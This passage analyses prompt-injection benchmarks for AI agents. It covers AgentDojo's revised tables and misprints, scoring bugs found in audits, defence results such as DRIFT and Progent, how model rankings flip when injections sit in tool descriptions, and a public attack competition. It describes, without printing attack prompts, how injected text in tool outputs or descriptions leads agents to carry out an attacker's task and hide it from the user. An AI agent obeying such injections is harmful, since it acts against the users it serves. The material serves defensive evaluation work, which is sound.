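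The paper also tests four defences on GPT-4o: delimiters around each tool's output, the injection detector, repetition of the user's request after each tool call, and the tool filter.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.07 → 69.0 | 44.99 → 50.01 | 53.10 → 57.69 |
| Delimiters | 72.66 | 50.24 → 55.64 | 46.26 → 41.65 |
| Detector | 41.49 | 20.67 → 21.14 | 7.95 |
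| Repeated request | 73.13 → 85.53 | 65.66 → 67.25 | 30.84 → 27.82 |
| Tool filter | 73.13 | 53.26 → 56.28 | 7.47 → 6.84 |

The first row gives the attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o as 57.69%, but elsewhere in the current paper, the table of models gives 47.69% for the same agent and attack. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because 300 of 629 cases is 47.69%, while no whole number of cases gives 57.69% (362 would be 57.55% and 363 would be 57.71%).

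The paper's comparison of the four attack wordings supports this. The last row of the table below applies the stricter rule, which counts an attack as successful if any of the four wordings succeeds.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Attack success rate | Cases where the user task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak wording 1 | 3.66 | 32.75 |
| Weak wording 2 | 5.41 | 35.77 → 33.23 |
| Weak wording 3 | 5.72 | 31.48 |
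| Strong wording | 53.10 → 57.7 | 55.01 → 49.9 |
| Any of the four | 60.57 → 57.55 | 70.43 → 68.36 |

The current version reports success rates of 57.7% for the strong wording alone and 57.55% for the four together. This is impossible, because every success of the strong wording also counts as a success for the four together. If the rate for the strong wording is 47.69%, the combination adds 9.9 points, which matches the "another 10%" in the paper's text. Someone probably typed a 5 instead of a 4, and the mistake ended up in both tables.

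The misprint matters to anyone who uses the defence table by itself. Delimiters lower the attack success rate to 41.65%, which is a drop of 16 points from 57.69% but 6 points from 47.69%. The smaller drop is close to the 6.8 points in the June version.

The utility under attack in the same row, 50.01%, is probably another slip. It doesn't match a whole number of cases either, and the table of models lists 50.08%, which corresponds to 315 cases. The June version similarly listed the undefended agent's benign utility as 69.07% in one table and 69.00% in another, and only 69.00% matches a whole number of cases.

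The largest change in the defence table is to the benign utility of the repeated request, which rose from 73.13% to 85.53%, or by 78 cases. The June figure was identical to the tool filter's, which suggests that someone copied the wrong cell. It also made this defence's loss of utility under attack look unusually small, at 7.5 points, when the other set-ups lost between 20 and 24. With the current figure, the loss is about 20 points. In June, repeating the request seemed to add 4 points to GPT-4o's benign utility, and in the current version it adds 16.5.

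The revision hardly affected how well the defences compare with no defence at all. With 47.69% as the undefended rate, the share of successful attacks that each defence prevents is:

| Defence | June 2024 | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 12.9% | 12.7% |
| Detector | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| Repeated request | 41.9% | 41.7% |
| Tool filter | 85.9% | 85.7% |

So the absolute rates moved, but a reader choosing between these four defences would rank them the same way on security from either version.

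The margins of error in the comparison of wordings also changed, even where the rates stayed the same. The weakest wording has a rate of 3.66% in both versions, but its margin was 0.6 points in June and is 0.7 now. For the strong wording, the June margin was 1.6 points, although two other tables in the same version gave 3.9 points for the same result. A margin of 1.6 points would require about 3,770 independent cases, six times the 629 in the benchmark. The current margins for the single wordings correspond to about four times 629 cases. Once the misprint is corrected, every rate for a single wording matches a count out of 629, so the wider margin of 3.9 points is safer to use.

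### Why the figures changed

The tables and their captions do not explain the changes. In the paper's maintenance plan, the authors commit to fixing bugs in the benchmark's code and updating its content, and the software's release notes record such repairs separately. But finding a repair from the same period would not prove that it caused a particular change in the tables.

GPT-4o's benign utility is 434 cases in both versions, and its figures with delimiters, the detector and the tool filter also match exactly. New runs would hardly ever reproduce so many totals, so Debenedetti and colleagues probably kept GPT-4o's benign results and replaced the results under attack. For six of the other eight models that appear in both versions, the benign results changed as well.

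Chance could explain part of the fall in GPT-4o's attack success rate. On the assumptions of Miller's worked example, two runs on the same 629 cases would differ by no more than about 4.5 points 95% of the time, but the rate fell by 5.4 points. The pattern across the nine models and the four defended set-ups is more telling, because ten of the eleven attack success rates that changed went down. If each had been equally likely to rise or fall, such a lopsided result would occur only about 1% of the time.

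A change that affected most of the runs is therefore a more likely explanation than luck. It could have been a repaired injection task, a stricter security check, or a change to the attack or the harness. The success rates of the three weak wordings stayed exactly the same, but that is little evidence for or against a stricter check. Each wording succeeded in only 23 to 36 cases, so a fall of 10%, like GPT-4o's, would have removed just two to four successes from each.

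Llama 3 is the exception, with a higher attack success rate in the current version. Its benign utility also rose, by 3.3 points. An agent that gets better at calling tools may complete more of the attacker's tasks as well as more of the user's, so a change in how the harness ran Llama could explain both increases, though this is a guess.

The authors' stored outputs could settle much of this by showing whether the agent took different steps or only the verdicts changed. New runs would not have been expensive, since the paper reports a cost of about US$35 for all 629 security cases on GPT-4o.

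### Sentences that did not change

Two claims in the introduction to both versions do not match the tables: that current models solve less than 66% of the tasks when there is no attack, and that attacks succeed against the best agents in less than 25% of cases.

GPT-4o's benign utility was already above 66% in the June version, at 69.00%. In the current version, three models are above 66%, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 78.22%. Attacks succeeded in more than 25% of cases against four models in the June version and five in the current one. In June, GPT-4o was the best-performing agent and also had the highest attack success rate, more than twice the 25% given in the introduction.

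The 66% may be an average that counts each user task once. If GPT-4o solved 64 of the 97 tasks, its score would be 65.98%. The tables appear to weight tasks by security cases, which would explain their higher figure. The 25% is harder to explain because the sentence is about the best models, while "less than 25%" would fit the average attack success rate over all models, which is 21.6% in the June version and 21.5% in the current one. Both numbers could also be left over from an earlier draft.

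The text on defences is also out of date: it gives the attack success rate with the tool filter as 7.5%, the June result, although the current table has 6.84%. The difference is only four cases and hardly matters in itself. But the old figures remain in the introduction and main text, which readers are more likely to quote than an appendix.

### Correction or moving target

These changes arguably show the system working properly. The authors corrected what looks like a wrongly copied cell, added a new model and replaced results they presumably had reason to think were worse. All 30 figures in the current table of models match whole numbers of cases. Four of the 27 in the June version did not, though they were off by at most 0.04 points. The June version is still online, so anyone can compare the two. A rule against revising preprints would have left the benign utility of the repeated request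 at 73.13%, which is 12 points too low.

The revision is less convenient for someone who relied on the June version. Suppose a paper from the summer of 2024 states that attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeed in 53.1% of cases. A reader who follows the link now finds 47.69% in one table and 57.69% in another, and may conclude that the citing paper is wrong. The citation was accurate when it was written, but the reader has to open the first version to check this.

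Mixing versions can also produce a comparison that no experiment supports. Someone might take the 46.26% attack success rate for delimiters from an older paper that quoted the June table, and the undefended rate of 47.69% from the current text. Delimiters would then seem to lower the rate by 1.4 points, although each version, with the misprint corrected, shows a drop of between 6 and 7 points. Combining June's undefended rate of 53.10% with the current 41.65% for delimiters gives a drop of 11.5 points.

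## Audits of benchmarks and re-runs in other software

Both the tables in the AgentDojo paper and the software behind them changed between June and November 2024. Debenedetti and colleagues distribute AgentDojo as a Python package and write a short note for each release. Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source software, copies these notes on its page *Recent Releases of agentdojo*. The notes list repairs to tasks, scoring checks and simulated tools. Any of these repairs can change a score even when the model, the defence and the attack stay the same.

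### Repairs in AgentDojo's release notes

In release 0.1.9, the maintainers repaired the Travel environment and created a new minor version of the benchmark. In the next release they fixed a problem with Google's Gemini models and reran Travel on them, and in 0.1.11 they added missing Travel results. The release notes do not describe the fault in Travel, so the direction of the error is unknown. An impossible user task would have made utility too low, while an impossible injection task would have made attack success too low.

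The Travel repair almost certainly came after the paper's June version, because it followed release 0.1.5, which added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that appears in the paper's current table but not in the June one. Between the two versions, successful attacks on GPT-4o fell by 34. Travel has 140 cases, so new Travel results could explain the whole fall if the attack success rate there fell by 24 percentage points. Only the stored outputs could confirm this. Release 0.1.8 may also explain why Llama 3 got better at both the user's tasks and the attacker's. That release let the harness read lists and dictionaries in tool calls written like Python code, which would have helped Llama 3 if the harness ran it with that format.

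The notes are more specific about release 0.1.15, which corrected imprecise security checks for Workspace injection tasks 4 and 5. In some edge cases, an agent could carry out task 4 correctly and still have the attack scored as a failure, which made the attack success rate too low and the agent look safer than it was. Each Workspace injection task appears in 40 of the original 629 cases, so a check that missed every success could lower the overall rate by up to 6.4 percentage points. The actual effect must have been smaller, because the fault occurred only in edge cases. It is unclear from the notes whether the check for task 5 made attack success look too high or too low.

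The maintainers updated some Banking checks in release 0.1.16, and in 0.1.21 they fixed several bugs in task verification that an outside contributor had spotted. Measured utility is too low if a check rejects correct work and too high if it accepts incomplete work, and it isn't clear from the release notes which happened here.

Faults can also occur in the simulated tools or in the code that connects the model to them. Until release 0.1.25, the calendar tool for rescheduling an event computed the wrong end time if the agent didn't supply one. An agent could make a reasonable call and still end up with an incorrect calendar, which would lower its utility. Release 0.1.26 addressed a problem with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which sometimes produced invalid tool names that its provider's service rejected when they were sent back. A run that stops at that point completes neither the user's task nor the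 attacker's, so a software fault can be mistaken for resistance to injection.

Government institutes also contributed repairs. The release after 0.1.22 credits fixes to "various tasks" to an account whose name ends in "aisi", and 0.1.30 credits repairs to benchmark version 1.2 partly to an account ending in "DSIT". The names suggest that the accounts belong to the UK's AI Security Institute and its parent department. *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) describes a separate copy of the benchmark made by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. The institute fixed bugs in the tasks and removed some low-quality ones. It also added Workspace injection tasks about stealing data in bulk and an environment that tests whether an attacker can get an agent to run code. The original project has since adopted most of the fixes and the new Workspace tasks.

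Readers can predict how removing a bad task will change a score only if they know why the task was bad. Removing a user task that no agent could finish raises utility, and removing an injection task that no agent could finish raises the attack success rate. Adding new injection tasks can raise or lower that rate.

The package and benchmark version numbers are easy to confuse. The repository of Debenedetti and colleagues lists 36 releases of the package but far fewer versions of the benchmark. The release between 0.1.22 and 0.1.24 is numbered 1.1.23, presumably a typo, and a reader could mistake it for benchmark version 1.1. Release 0.1.22 fixed inconsistencies in how the software handled benchmark versions, so the benchmark version recorded for earlier runs may be unreliable.

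The table gives the direction in which each kind of fault pushes the scores. The last two kinds come from an outside audit.

| Fault | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security check misses a completed attack | No effect | No effect | Too low |
| Security check counts an attack that failed | No effect | No effect | Too high |
| Utility check rejects correct work | Too low | Too low | No effect |
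| Utility check accepts unfinished work | Too high | Too high | No effect |
| Tool or model connection breaks down | Too low | Too low | Usually too low |
| Injection overwrites what the user task needs | No effect | Too low | Unclear |
| Benchmark hands the agent the attacker's tool | Unclear | Unclear | Too high |

A fault that affects the defended and undefended agents equally may not change their ranking. But faults often affect them unequally, because a defence changes what the agent reads and does, and therefore how often it encounters the fault.

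### Injections that erase the user's task

The paper *Indirect Prompt Injections* proposes a defence and audits the benchmarks used to test it. The defence uses two "firewalls", each an LLM placed between the agent and its tools. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from what the agent sends to a tool, and the Sanitizer removes suspected injections from what the tool returns. The Sanitizer reduced attack success on AgentDojo to practically zero, which the researchers took partly as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were weak. They also found two faults in how AgentDojo measures utility.

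In some cases the injection replaces information that the user task needs. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, but the attacker's text has replaced the items, the amount and the account number, so even an agent that ignores the injection can't pay the bill. The researchers restored the bill and placed the injection after it.

The second fault is that some scoring rules are too strict. In one Slack task, the agent must summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The utility check requires exactly one new message in her inbox, so an agent that sends her a correct summary and then another message fails. The researchers changed such checks to test for the right content.

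They then tested the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o on the original and repaired benchmarks, three times each. The percentages below are unweighted averages across the four environments.

| Defence | Utility under attack, original → repaired | Attack success rate, original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.87 → 72.19 | 34.22 → 34.32 |
| Repeated request | 69.91 → 79.86 | 23.72 → 22.38 |
| Delimiters | 66.23 → 75.20 | 18.99 → 18.85 |
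| Sanitizer | 67.99 → 72.59 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Minimizer | 54.86 → 64.04 | 13.39 → 13.64 |
| Both firewalls | 60.50 → 66.52 | 0.16 → 0.00 |
| Detector | 32.02 → 39.65 | 14.00 → 15.50 |

Utility under attack rose by 11.3 points for the undefended agent, while attack success hardly changed. Weighting by cases gives a similar rise, from 56.1% to 66.1%. The undefended agent's benign utility fell by only one point, from 83.0% to 82.0%, as expected if most of the problems came from the injections. Llama 3.3 70B gained 10.6 points of utility under attack and Qwen3 8B gained 8.2, so the effect is not limited to GPT-4o.

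On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer seemed to raise GPT-4o's utility under attack by 7 points. On the repaired benchmark, the gain is 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Delimiters ranked below the Sanitizer on this measure before the repair and now rank above it. With no attack, the Sanitizer still lowers utility by about 15 points. The security result holds, but the evidence no longer shows that the Sanitizer also helps agents finish their work under attack.

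Part of the rise may come from a change in what counts as a solved task. In the researchers' example of a repaired case, the agent pays the bill but also makes the attacker's transfer. They describe the user task as solved, although the AgentDojo paper's definition rules out harmful side effects. The original checks already passed many such runs. In Slack, the undefended agent's utility under attack and attack success added up to 126% before the repair, so it completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 26% of runs. After the repair, the two rates added up to 144%.

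The results for each environment fit this explanation. In Slack, the repair raised utility under attack by 19 to 20 points both with and without the Sanitizer, as expected from restoring lost information. In the other three environments, utility under attack rose by 8 to 9 points without the Sanitizer, but with it either rose by at most 2 points or fell. An agent protected by the Sanitizer almost never carries out the attacker's task, so it gains little when a check stops penalising extra actions.

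The audit also contains errors. Its main comparison lists attack success against undefended GPT-4o as 57.69%, repeating the probable misprint in the AgentDojo paper, whose detailed results give 34.22%. In the repaired benchmark's results, four of Qwen3 32B's seven Workspace rows match GPT-4o's on all three metrics, including the variation between runs, so they were almost certainly copied. The apparent copying put the undefended Qwen3 32B agent's attack success in Workspace at 13.87%, compared with 3.10% on the original benchmark, and raised its overall rate by nearly 3 points.

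### Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent

*Indirect Prompt Injections* found a more serious fault in Agent Security Bench, another test of attacks on agents. The agent in this benchmark splits each job into two parts and chooses tools for each. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, whether or not the agent chose it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls that tool. A real attacker would first have to get the agent to select the tool. When the researchers let the agent choose from the full set, which still contained the attacker's tools, attack success fell to 9.25%.

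The paper's summary compares this with 73.58% before the repair, but the 73.58% belongs to an agent defended with delimiters. The undefended agent's rate was 67.50%, so the like-for-like drop is 58 points instead of 64. That is still enormous. It also depends heavily on the model:

| Undefended model | Original attack success rate | Without the forced tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.50 | 9.25 |
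| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58 | 52.92 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92 | 10.75 |

The researchers conclude that flaws in the benchmark caused most of the original attack success. This is true for GPT-4o but not for Llama, whose attack success rate after the repair was still 85% of the original. One likely reason is that Llama tended to call every available tool, so it would call the attacker's tool even when the injected prompt was weak.

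Agent Security Bench's utility score is weak because it checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, which return fixed text regardless of what the agent asks. Llama 3.3 70B got a perfect utility score when it was not under attack. An agent could call the right tools in the wrong order, such as making a payment before checking the balance, without losing points.

The audit also states that calling an attacker's tool sets the utility score to zero, but its own results don't fit this. Undefended GPT-4o had 67.50% attack success and 68.75% utility under the same attack. If no run could count towards both rates, they could not add up to more than 100%.

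A third benchmark, InjecAgent, simulates its tool calls in advance and reports attack success but not utility. Some of its injections read like ordinary content for the user's job, so it is unclear whether following them is a mistake. Its "enhanced" attacks, meant to be stronger, succeeded against GPT-4o in 3.8% of cases, compared with 8.3% for the basic ones. The researchers suspect that the added wording makes the attacks easier for recent models to detect.

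They recommend that nobody use InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench figures in future security evaluations, and that AgentDojo users switch to their repaired version. The advice on Agent Security Bench is well supported for attack success figures. Utility figures from the repaired AgentDojo are not comparable with those from the original, and a paper that names only "AgentDojo" no longer makes clear which version was used.

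### The Inspect re-run

Inspect is evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, and Inspect Evals is the institute's collection of benchmarks for it. The page on Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark compares Inspect Evals results from 16 June 2025 with figures from the original leaderboard. Both sets of results are listed with the same attack and model snapshots, and neither uses a defence.

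| Model and metric | Original leaderboard | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024): benign utility | 69.07% | 68.8% ± 4.8 |
| GPT-4o: utility under attack | 50.08% | 49.4% ± 1.6 |
| GPT-4o: attack success rate | 47.69% | 31.4% ± 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: benign utility | 88.66% | 83.3% ± 3.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: utility under attack | 77.27% | 71.9% ± 1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: attack success rate | 7.31% | 8.5% ± 0.9 |

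GPT-4o's utility is almost the same in both sets of results, but attacks on it succeeded 16 points less often in Inspect. Attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more often in Inspect, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

The leaderboard's percentages correspond to attack success rates of 300 and 46 out of 629, and benign utilities of 67 and 86 out of 97. The leaderboard therefore counts each user task once when measuring benign utility, whereas the paper appears to count each security case. This also explains the out-of-place 69.07% in the paper's June version, which is 67 out of 97.

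The benign utility scores on Inspect's page correspond to 66 and 80 completed user tasks out of 96. The page lists 20 user tasks for Slack, one fewer than the original, and 14 injection tasks for Workspace instead of 6. Without the extra tasks that need a terminal, these counts give 560 + 100 + 140 + 144 = 944 security cases. The attack success rates correspond to 296 and 80 successes among those cases. At these sample sizes, the ± values equal one standard error, not a 95% margin.

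On the leaderboard, 300 attacks on GPT-4o succeeded, compared with 296 in Inspect, which had 315 more cases. The change in the mix of cases could therefore explain a large part of the gap. How large depends on how often attacks succeeded in the 320 new Workspace cases, which can't be determined from the published results. The next table assumes that the old cases had the same results in both runs, and that attacks had succeeded in all five cases of the missing Slack task, since attacks on GPT-4o nearly always worked in Slack.

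| Attack success in the 320 new cases | Expected overall rate | Gap explained (of 16.3 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.3% | All |
| 10% | 34.6% | 13.0 points |
| 25% | 39.7% | 8.0 points |
| 50% | 48.2% | None |

The mix explains the entire gap only if at most one of the 320 new attacks succeeded against GPT-4o. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 34 to 39 successes out of 320, or 11% to 12%. That difference would be odd, because GPT-4o was much easier to hijack overall. It is possible, though, because stealing data in bulk takes several steps and GPT-4o, the weaker agent, may have failed to complete them.

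If the new attacks instead worked on GPT-4o 11% of the time, the mix of old and new cases would explain nearly 13 points of the gap, and success in the old cases would have fallen from about 47% to 42%. Two single runs could differ by that much by chance.

The firewall audit's results allow a rough check of how much Workspace's greater weight lowers the overall attack success rate. The audit's version of the benchmark also had 14 Workspace injection tasks, and attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded in 11.6% of Workspace cases and 27% to 61% of cases in the other suites. Applying those rates gives an overall rate of 29.2% for the original 629 cases and 23.1% for Inspect's 944. If the new tasks are as hard as the old ones, the greater weight alone lowers the rate by about 6 points. The audit used a later GPT-4o snapshot and apparently a different wording of the attack, so its rates may not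 hold for the May snapshot.

Inspect also runs the agent with its own loop of model calls and tool calls, and all its tasks are at benchmark version 1.2.1, which includes the repairs made since 2024. The corrected check on Workspace injection task 4 should have raised attack success, so that repair cannot have caused the fall. The attack addresses the model by name, and in the AgentDojo paper a wrong name cut its success rate against GPT-4o to 23.7%. If Inspect filled in the name differently, that alone could have lowered the rate, though the results contain no evidence that it did.

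Readers can't tell from the leaderboard's dates when the old runs took place. The GPT-4o entry is dated 5 June 2024, but the paper's first version, from the same month, reports 53.10% for that agent. The entry may have kept its old date when new results replaced the original ones.

Publishing the results for each environment would immediately show whether the old cases changed. Running the original package on benchmark version 1.2.1 with the same 944 cases would be a cleaner test, because only the harness would differ from Inspect's run. Inspect does not support older task versions, so it cannot run the original tasks without modification.

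Until someone does this, the 31.4% can't be read as a failed replication of the 47.69% or as an improvement in GPT-4o. Anyone who tests a defence in Inspect also needs an undefended result from Inspect. Otherwise, a defended agent at 30% would look like a large improvement on the leaderboard's 47.69%, although it would be only 1.4 percentage points below the undefended result in Inspect.

### Eight cybersecurity benchmarks

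In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published a much broader audit, this time of tests that ask models about cybersecurity. It covered ten models, from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to small models trained for security work, and eight benchmarks with 48,662 scored questions. For each benchmark, the researchers reconstructed the documented procedure and the released code separately and recorded where the two differed. Where possible, they then changed one setting at a time.

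They found 15 recurring faults, which they call failure modes, in the data, prompts, running of the model, scoring and averaging. Correcting a fault could move a model's score by more than 80 points. In RedSage-Bench, for example, the software stopped each model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before answering, so it was cut off before giving any answer. Letting it finish, and removing the reasoning before scoring, raised its score by 85.9 points.

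Most effects were much smaller, as the medians for the affected models show:

| Fault or choice | Models affected | Largest effect (points) | Median effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software stops the model too early | 1 of 10 | 85.9 | not given |
| Too little room for the answer | 1 of 10 | 81 | not given |
| Different rules for finding the answer in the text | 8 of 10 | 79.7 | 1.3 |
| Scoring by answer probabilities or by written answers | 8 of 10 | 40.9 | 2.8 |
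| Different ways of prompting | 10 of 10 | 40 | 7 |

The extreme shifts come from failures that affect particular models. A typical model's score changes by a point or two when the rule for extracting its answer changes, which still matters when models have similar scores.

Berriche and colleagues distinguish analyses that rescore stored answers, such as the comparison of rules for finding an answer, from analyses that generate new answers. They had to generate new answers for the early stop in RedSage-Bench, because the stored ones were empty, and for changes to the prompts.

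The researchers also ran all eight benchmarks in a common harness that standardised nine settings wherever the tasks allowed. Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark. That threshold is fairly easy to reach, because each model had eight chances and closely matched models can swap several places after a small change. The harness also reflects the researchers' own choices, including the use of a fixed LLM to judge answers, and they present it as a diagnostic tool rather than the correct way to score.

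The answer keys contained errors too. The researchers flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the official answer, and an automated checker with access to search examined 998 of them. It confirmed errors in the key for 238 questions (23.8%) and found the key correct for 653. The 23.8% applies only to these suspicious questions, not to all questions. Agreement among models is a poor substitute for checking the answer, because when most models disagreed with the key, they were wrong more often than right.

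None of these benchmarks tests an injection defence. The models answer questions, with no attacker and no user task to protect, so the audit's figures can't be used to estimate how much an AgentDojo score might change. Similar breakdowns occur in agent tests, as the repairs for Gemini and Claude 3.5 Haiku show, but they are harder to notice there because they can lower the attack success rate instead of producing a suspiciously bad score.

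## Tests across models and over time

A defence's score depends on the model used in the test, and that model can change in three ways. Researchers may test the defence on a newer model than the original paper used. A provider may start using the same name for a different model, often without outsiders noticing. Or the provider may withdraw the model, and then nobody can repeat the test.

### A new model under the same defence

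A stronger model can make a defence look better even if the defence works exactly as before. In a made-up example, a filter blocks four out of five attacks that would have succeeded, but also makes the agent fail one in ten of the tasks it would have completed.

| Model | Benign utility, without → with filter | Attack success rate, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 70% → 63% | 50% → 10% |
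| Newer | 90% → 81% | 10% → 2% |

The defended agents' utility rose from 63% to 81%, and attack success against them fell from 10% to 2%. The filter contributed nothing to either change, but a reader who sees only the defended agents' results can't tell that.

Some recent models already resemble the newer one in this example. Ma and colleagues found that a static attack on DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded in less than 10% of cases with no defence. A filter called PIGuard lowered that to 0.0%, but it also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. The 0.0% score is only a small improvement, because few attacks succeeded without the filter.

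*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports undefended results next to the defended ones. DRIFT is a system-level defence with three parts. Before the agent reads any outside data, a planner lists the tool calls the user's request should need and the values those calls should contain. A validator compares each call with the plan. It allows unplanned calls that only read data. If an unplanned call would change data or contact a third party, an LLM judges whether it fits the user's request. An isolator removes any instructions in tool results that conflict with the request. A real user could approve a doubtful call, but the tests counted every such call as refused.

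DRIFT lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 51.7% to 1.7% for GPT-4o, and from 30.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4o-mini. The drop was 50 percentage points for GPT-4o and 29 for GPT-4o-mini, but DRIFT prevented almost the same share of the successful attacks on each model (over 95%). The drop in points was larger for GPT-4o because it was easier to attack without the defence.

The comparison with Progent, a defence that limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, uses only GPT-4o-mini. With Progent, the attack success rate on that model was 9.4%, which is 69% lower than without a defence. Comparing the 9.4% with the rate for undefended GPT-4o would overstate the reduction as 82%.

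The table shows the GPT-4o-mini results. For comparison, the last column gives the share of attacks prevented on GPT-4o. The value for DRIFT comes from the DRIFT paper, and the rest come from Debenedetti and colleagues.

| Defence | Utility under attack, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success rate, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks prevented, GPT-4o-mini | Attacks prevented, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 30.7% | | |
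| Delimiters | 41.0% | 41.8% | −36% | 13% |
| Repeated request | 47.1% | 15.5% | 50% | 42% |
| Detector | 21.2% | 13.0% | 58% | 83% |
| Progent | 45.6% | 9.4% | 69% | |
| Tool filter | 50.4% | 7.6% | 75% | 86% |
| DRIFT | 50.9% | 1.4% | 96% | 97% |

(The DRIFT paper prints these utility figures in a table of costs "without attack", but they match its results under attack.)

The five defences with results on both models rank in the same order, which is some reassurance for readers choosing between them. The sizes of the effects are less stable: delimiters helped GPT-4o a little but apparently made GPT-4o-mini easier to attack. The model may not be the only reason for this difference. The undefended GPT-4o-mini agent used ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning between tool calls, and the agent with delimiters may have run differently.

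The detector's drop from 83% to 58% is also hard to attribute to the model alone, since a detector screens much the same text whichever model reads it afterwards. The benchmark had changed too. Li and colleagues say it has 629 cases, a version with 240 in Workspace, but their Workspace utility of 59.64% matches 334 out of 560 cases and isn't possible with 240. They must have used a later version, with 949 cases in total. Their overall figures are unweighted averages of the four environments. DRIFT's 1.35% attack success rate on GPT-4o-mini corresponds to 10 successful attacks, seven of them in Banking, and weighting by cases would give 1.05%.

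A new model can also change the defence itself. DRIFT's planner, validator and isolator all rely on an LLM. If the same model runs both the agent and the defence, an upgrade improves both at once, and a single before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. Upgrading only the agent, then only the defence, would show which upgrade affects the score.

With GPT-4o-mini, the planner alone cut attack success to 2.1%, but benign utility fell from 63.6% to 43.2% because the agent could not depart from its plan. Adding the validator raised benign utility to 58.5% but also raised attack success to 5.4%. Adding the isolator then cut attack success to 1.4%, with benign utility at 57.3%. A model that planned better might lose less utility with the planner alone, leaving less for the validator to recover.

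Progent's own results cannot replace the missing GPT-4o figure. *Progent* (2025) mostly used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, but it also changed AgentDojo. It describes two Travel injection tasks as unrealistic because they only push the agent towards a different legitimate hotel. Each Travel injection task appears in 20 cases, so leaving out two would remove 40. The paper also objects to a Slack check that counts an attack as successful when the agent calls the attacker's tool, even if the call fails. A reader who took Progent's score from one paper and DRIFT's from the other could be comparing different models on different tests.

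### Model rankings depend on where the attack enters

Developers who replace one model with another want to know which is safer. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer depends on where the agent encounters the injection. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four environments and gave the agent an extra tool that the attacker controlled. They put the injection either in the tool's output or in its description, which the model sees before it chooses a tool. The injected text, user task, attacker's goal and scoring were the same in both conditions.

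The 13 models form 78 pairs. In 35 of them (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%), the model that looked safer on tool outputs looked less safe on tool descriptions, or vice versa. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, so knowing how the models ranked on tool outputs helps very little in predicting how they ranked on tool descriptions. In Banking and Workspace, the rankings disagreed on more than half of the pairs.

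Two models show how misleading a single test can be:

| Model | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |

A developer who switched from GPT-4.1 to Gemini-3-Flash based on the first column would expect attacks to succeed one sixth as often, but attacks through tool descriptions would succeed eleven times as often.

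Most models did not have such a large hidden weakness. Using the worse of the two results instead of the tool-output result raised the attack success rate by 9.1 points on average, but the median rise was only 1.4 points. Gemini-3-Flash accounts for about half of the average rise, which is 4.3 points without it. The count of reversed pairs also gives the same weight to a swap between two nearly equal models as to one between GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. The 44.9% is good evidence that the ranking is unstable, but many of the reversals may matter little in practice.

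The difference could also arise because an agent receives a tool's description in every run but receives its output only if it calls the tool. A low success rate for attacks in tool outputs could therefore mean that the model did not follow the injected instructions, or that it rarely called the attacker's tool. Counting the runs in which the model received the injection would distinguish the two.

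Each model's weaker place was fairly consistent across types of work. Sakib and colleagues used three environments to predict which place of attack would be worse for a given model in the fourth, and were right in 40 of 52 cases. Testing only the predicted place gave an average attack success rate of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for testing only tool outputs and 46.5% for the worse of the two places. A developer who can't test both places in every environment could therefore test both in a few and concentrate on the weaker one elsewhere.

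Two defences, repeating the user's request and marking untrusted data, worked well against injections in tool outputs but much less well against injections in tool descriptions. A tool filter that took the descriptions into account reduced both kinds of attack. A defence's score on tool outputs therefore does not show that it will protect an agent that uses tools written by strangers.

### A public competition and its next rounds

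AgentDojo's usual attacks date from 2024, and newer models may resist them only because the attacks are old. A competition is one way to get new attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on what appears to be the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and gave the user no sign of this in its final answer.

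Attackers succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These percentages are much lower than many AgentDojo scores because they have a different denominator. AgentDojo usually tries one finished attack on each case. The competition divided successes by all attempts, including those made while participants were still working out what to do, and counted a success only if the participant submitted it for judging. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least one worked in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). At least one attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in all 37. The published rates exclude a first round with four scenarios.

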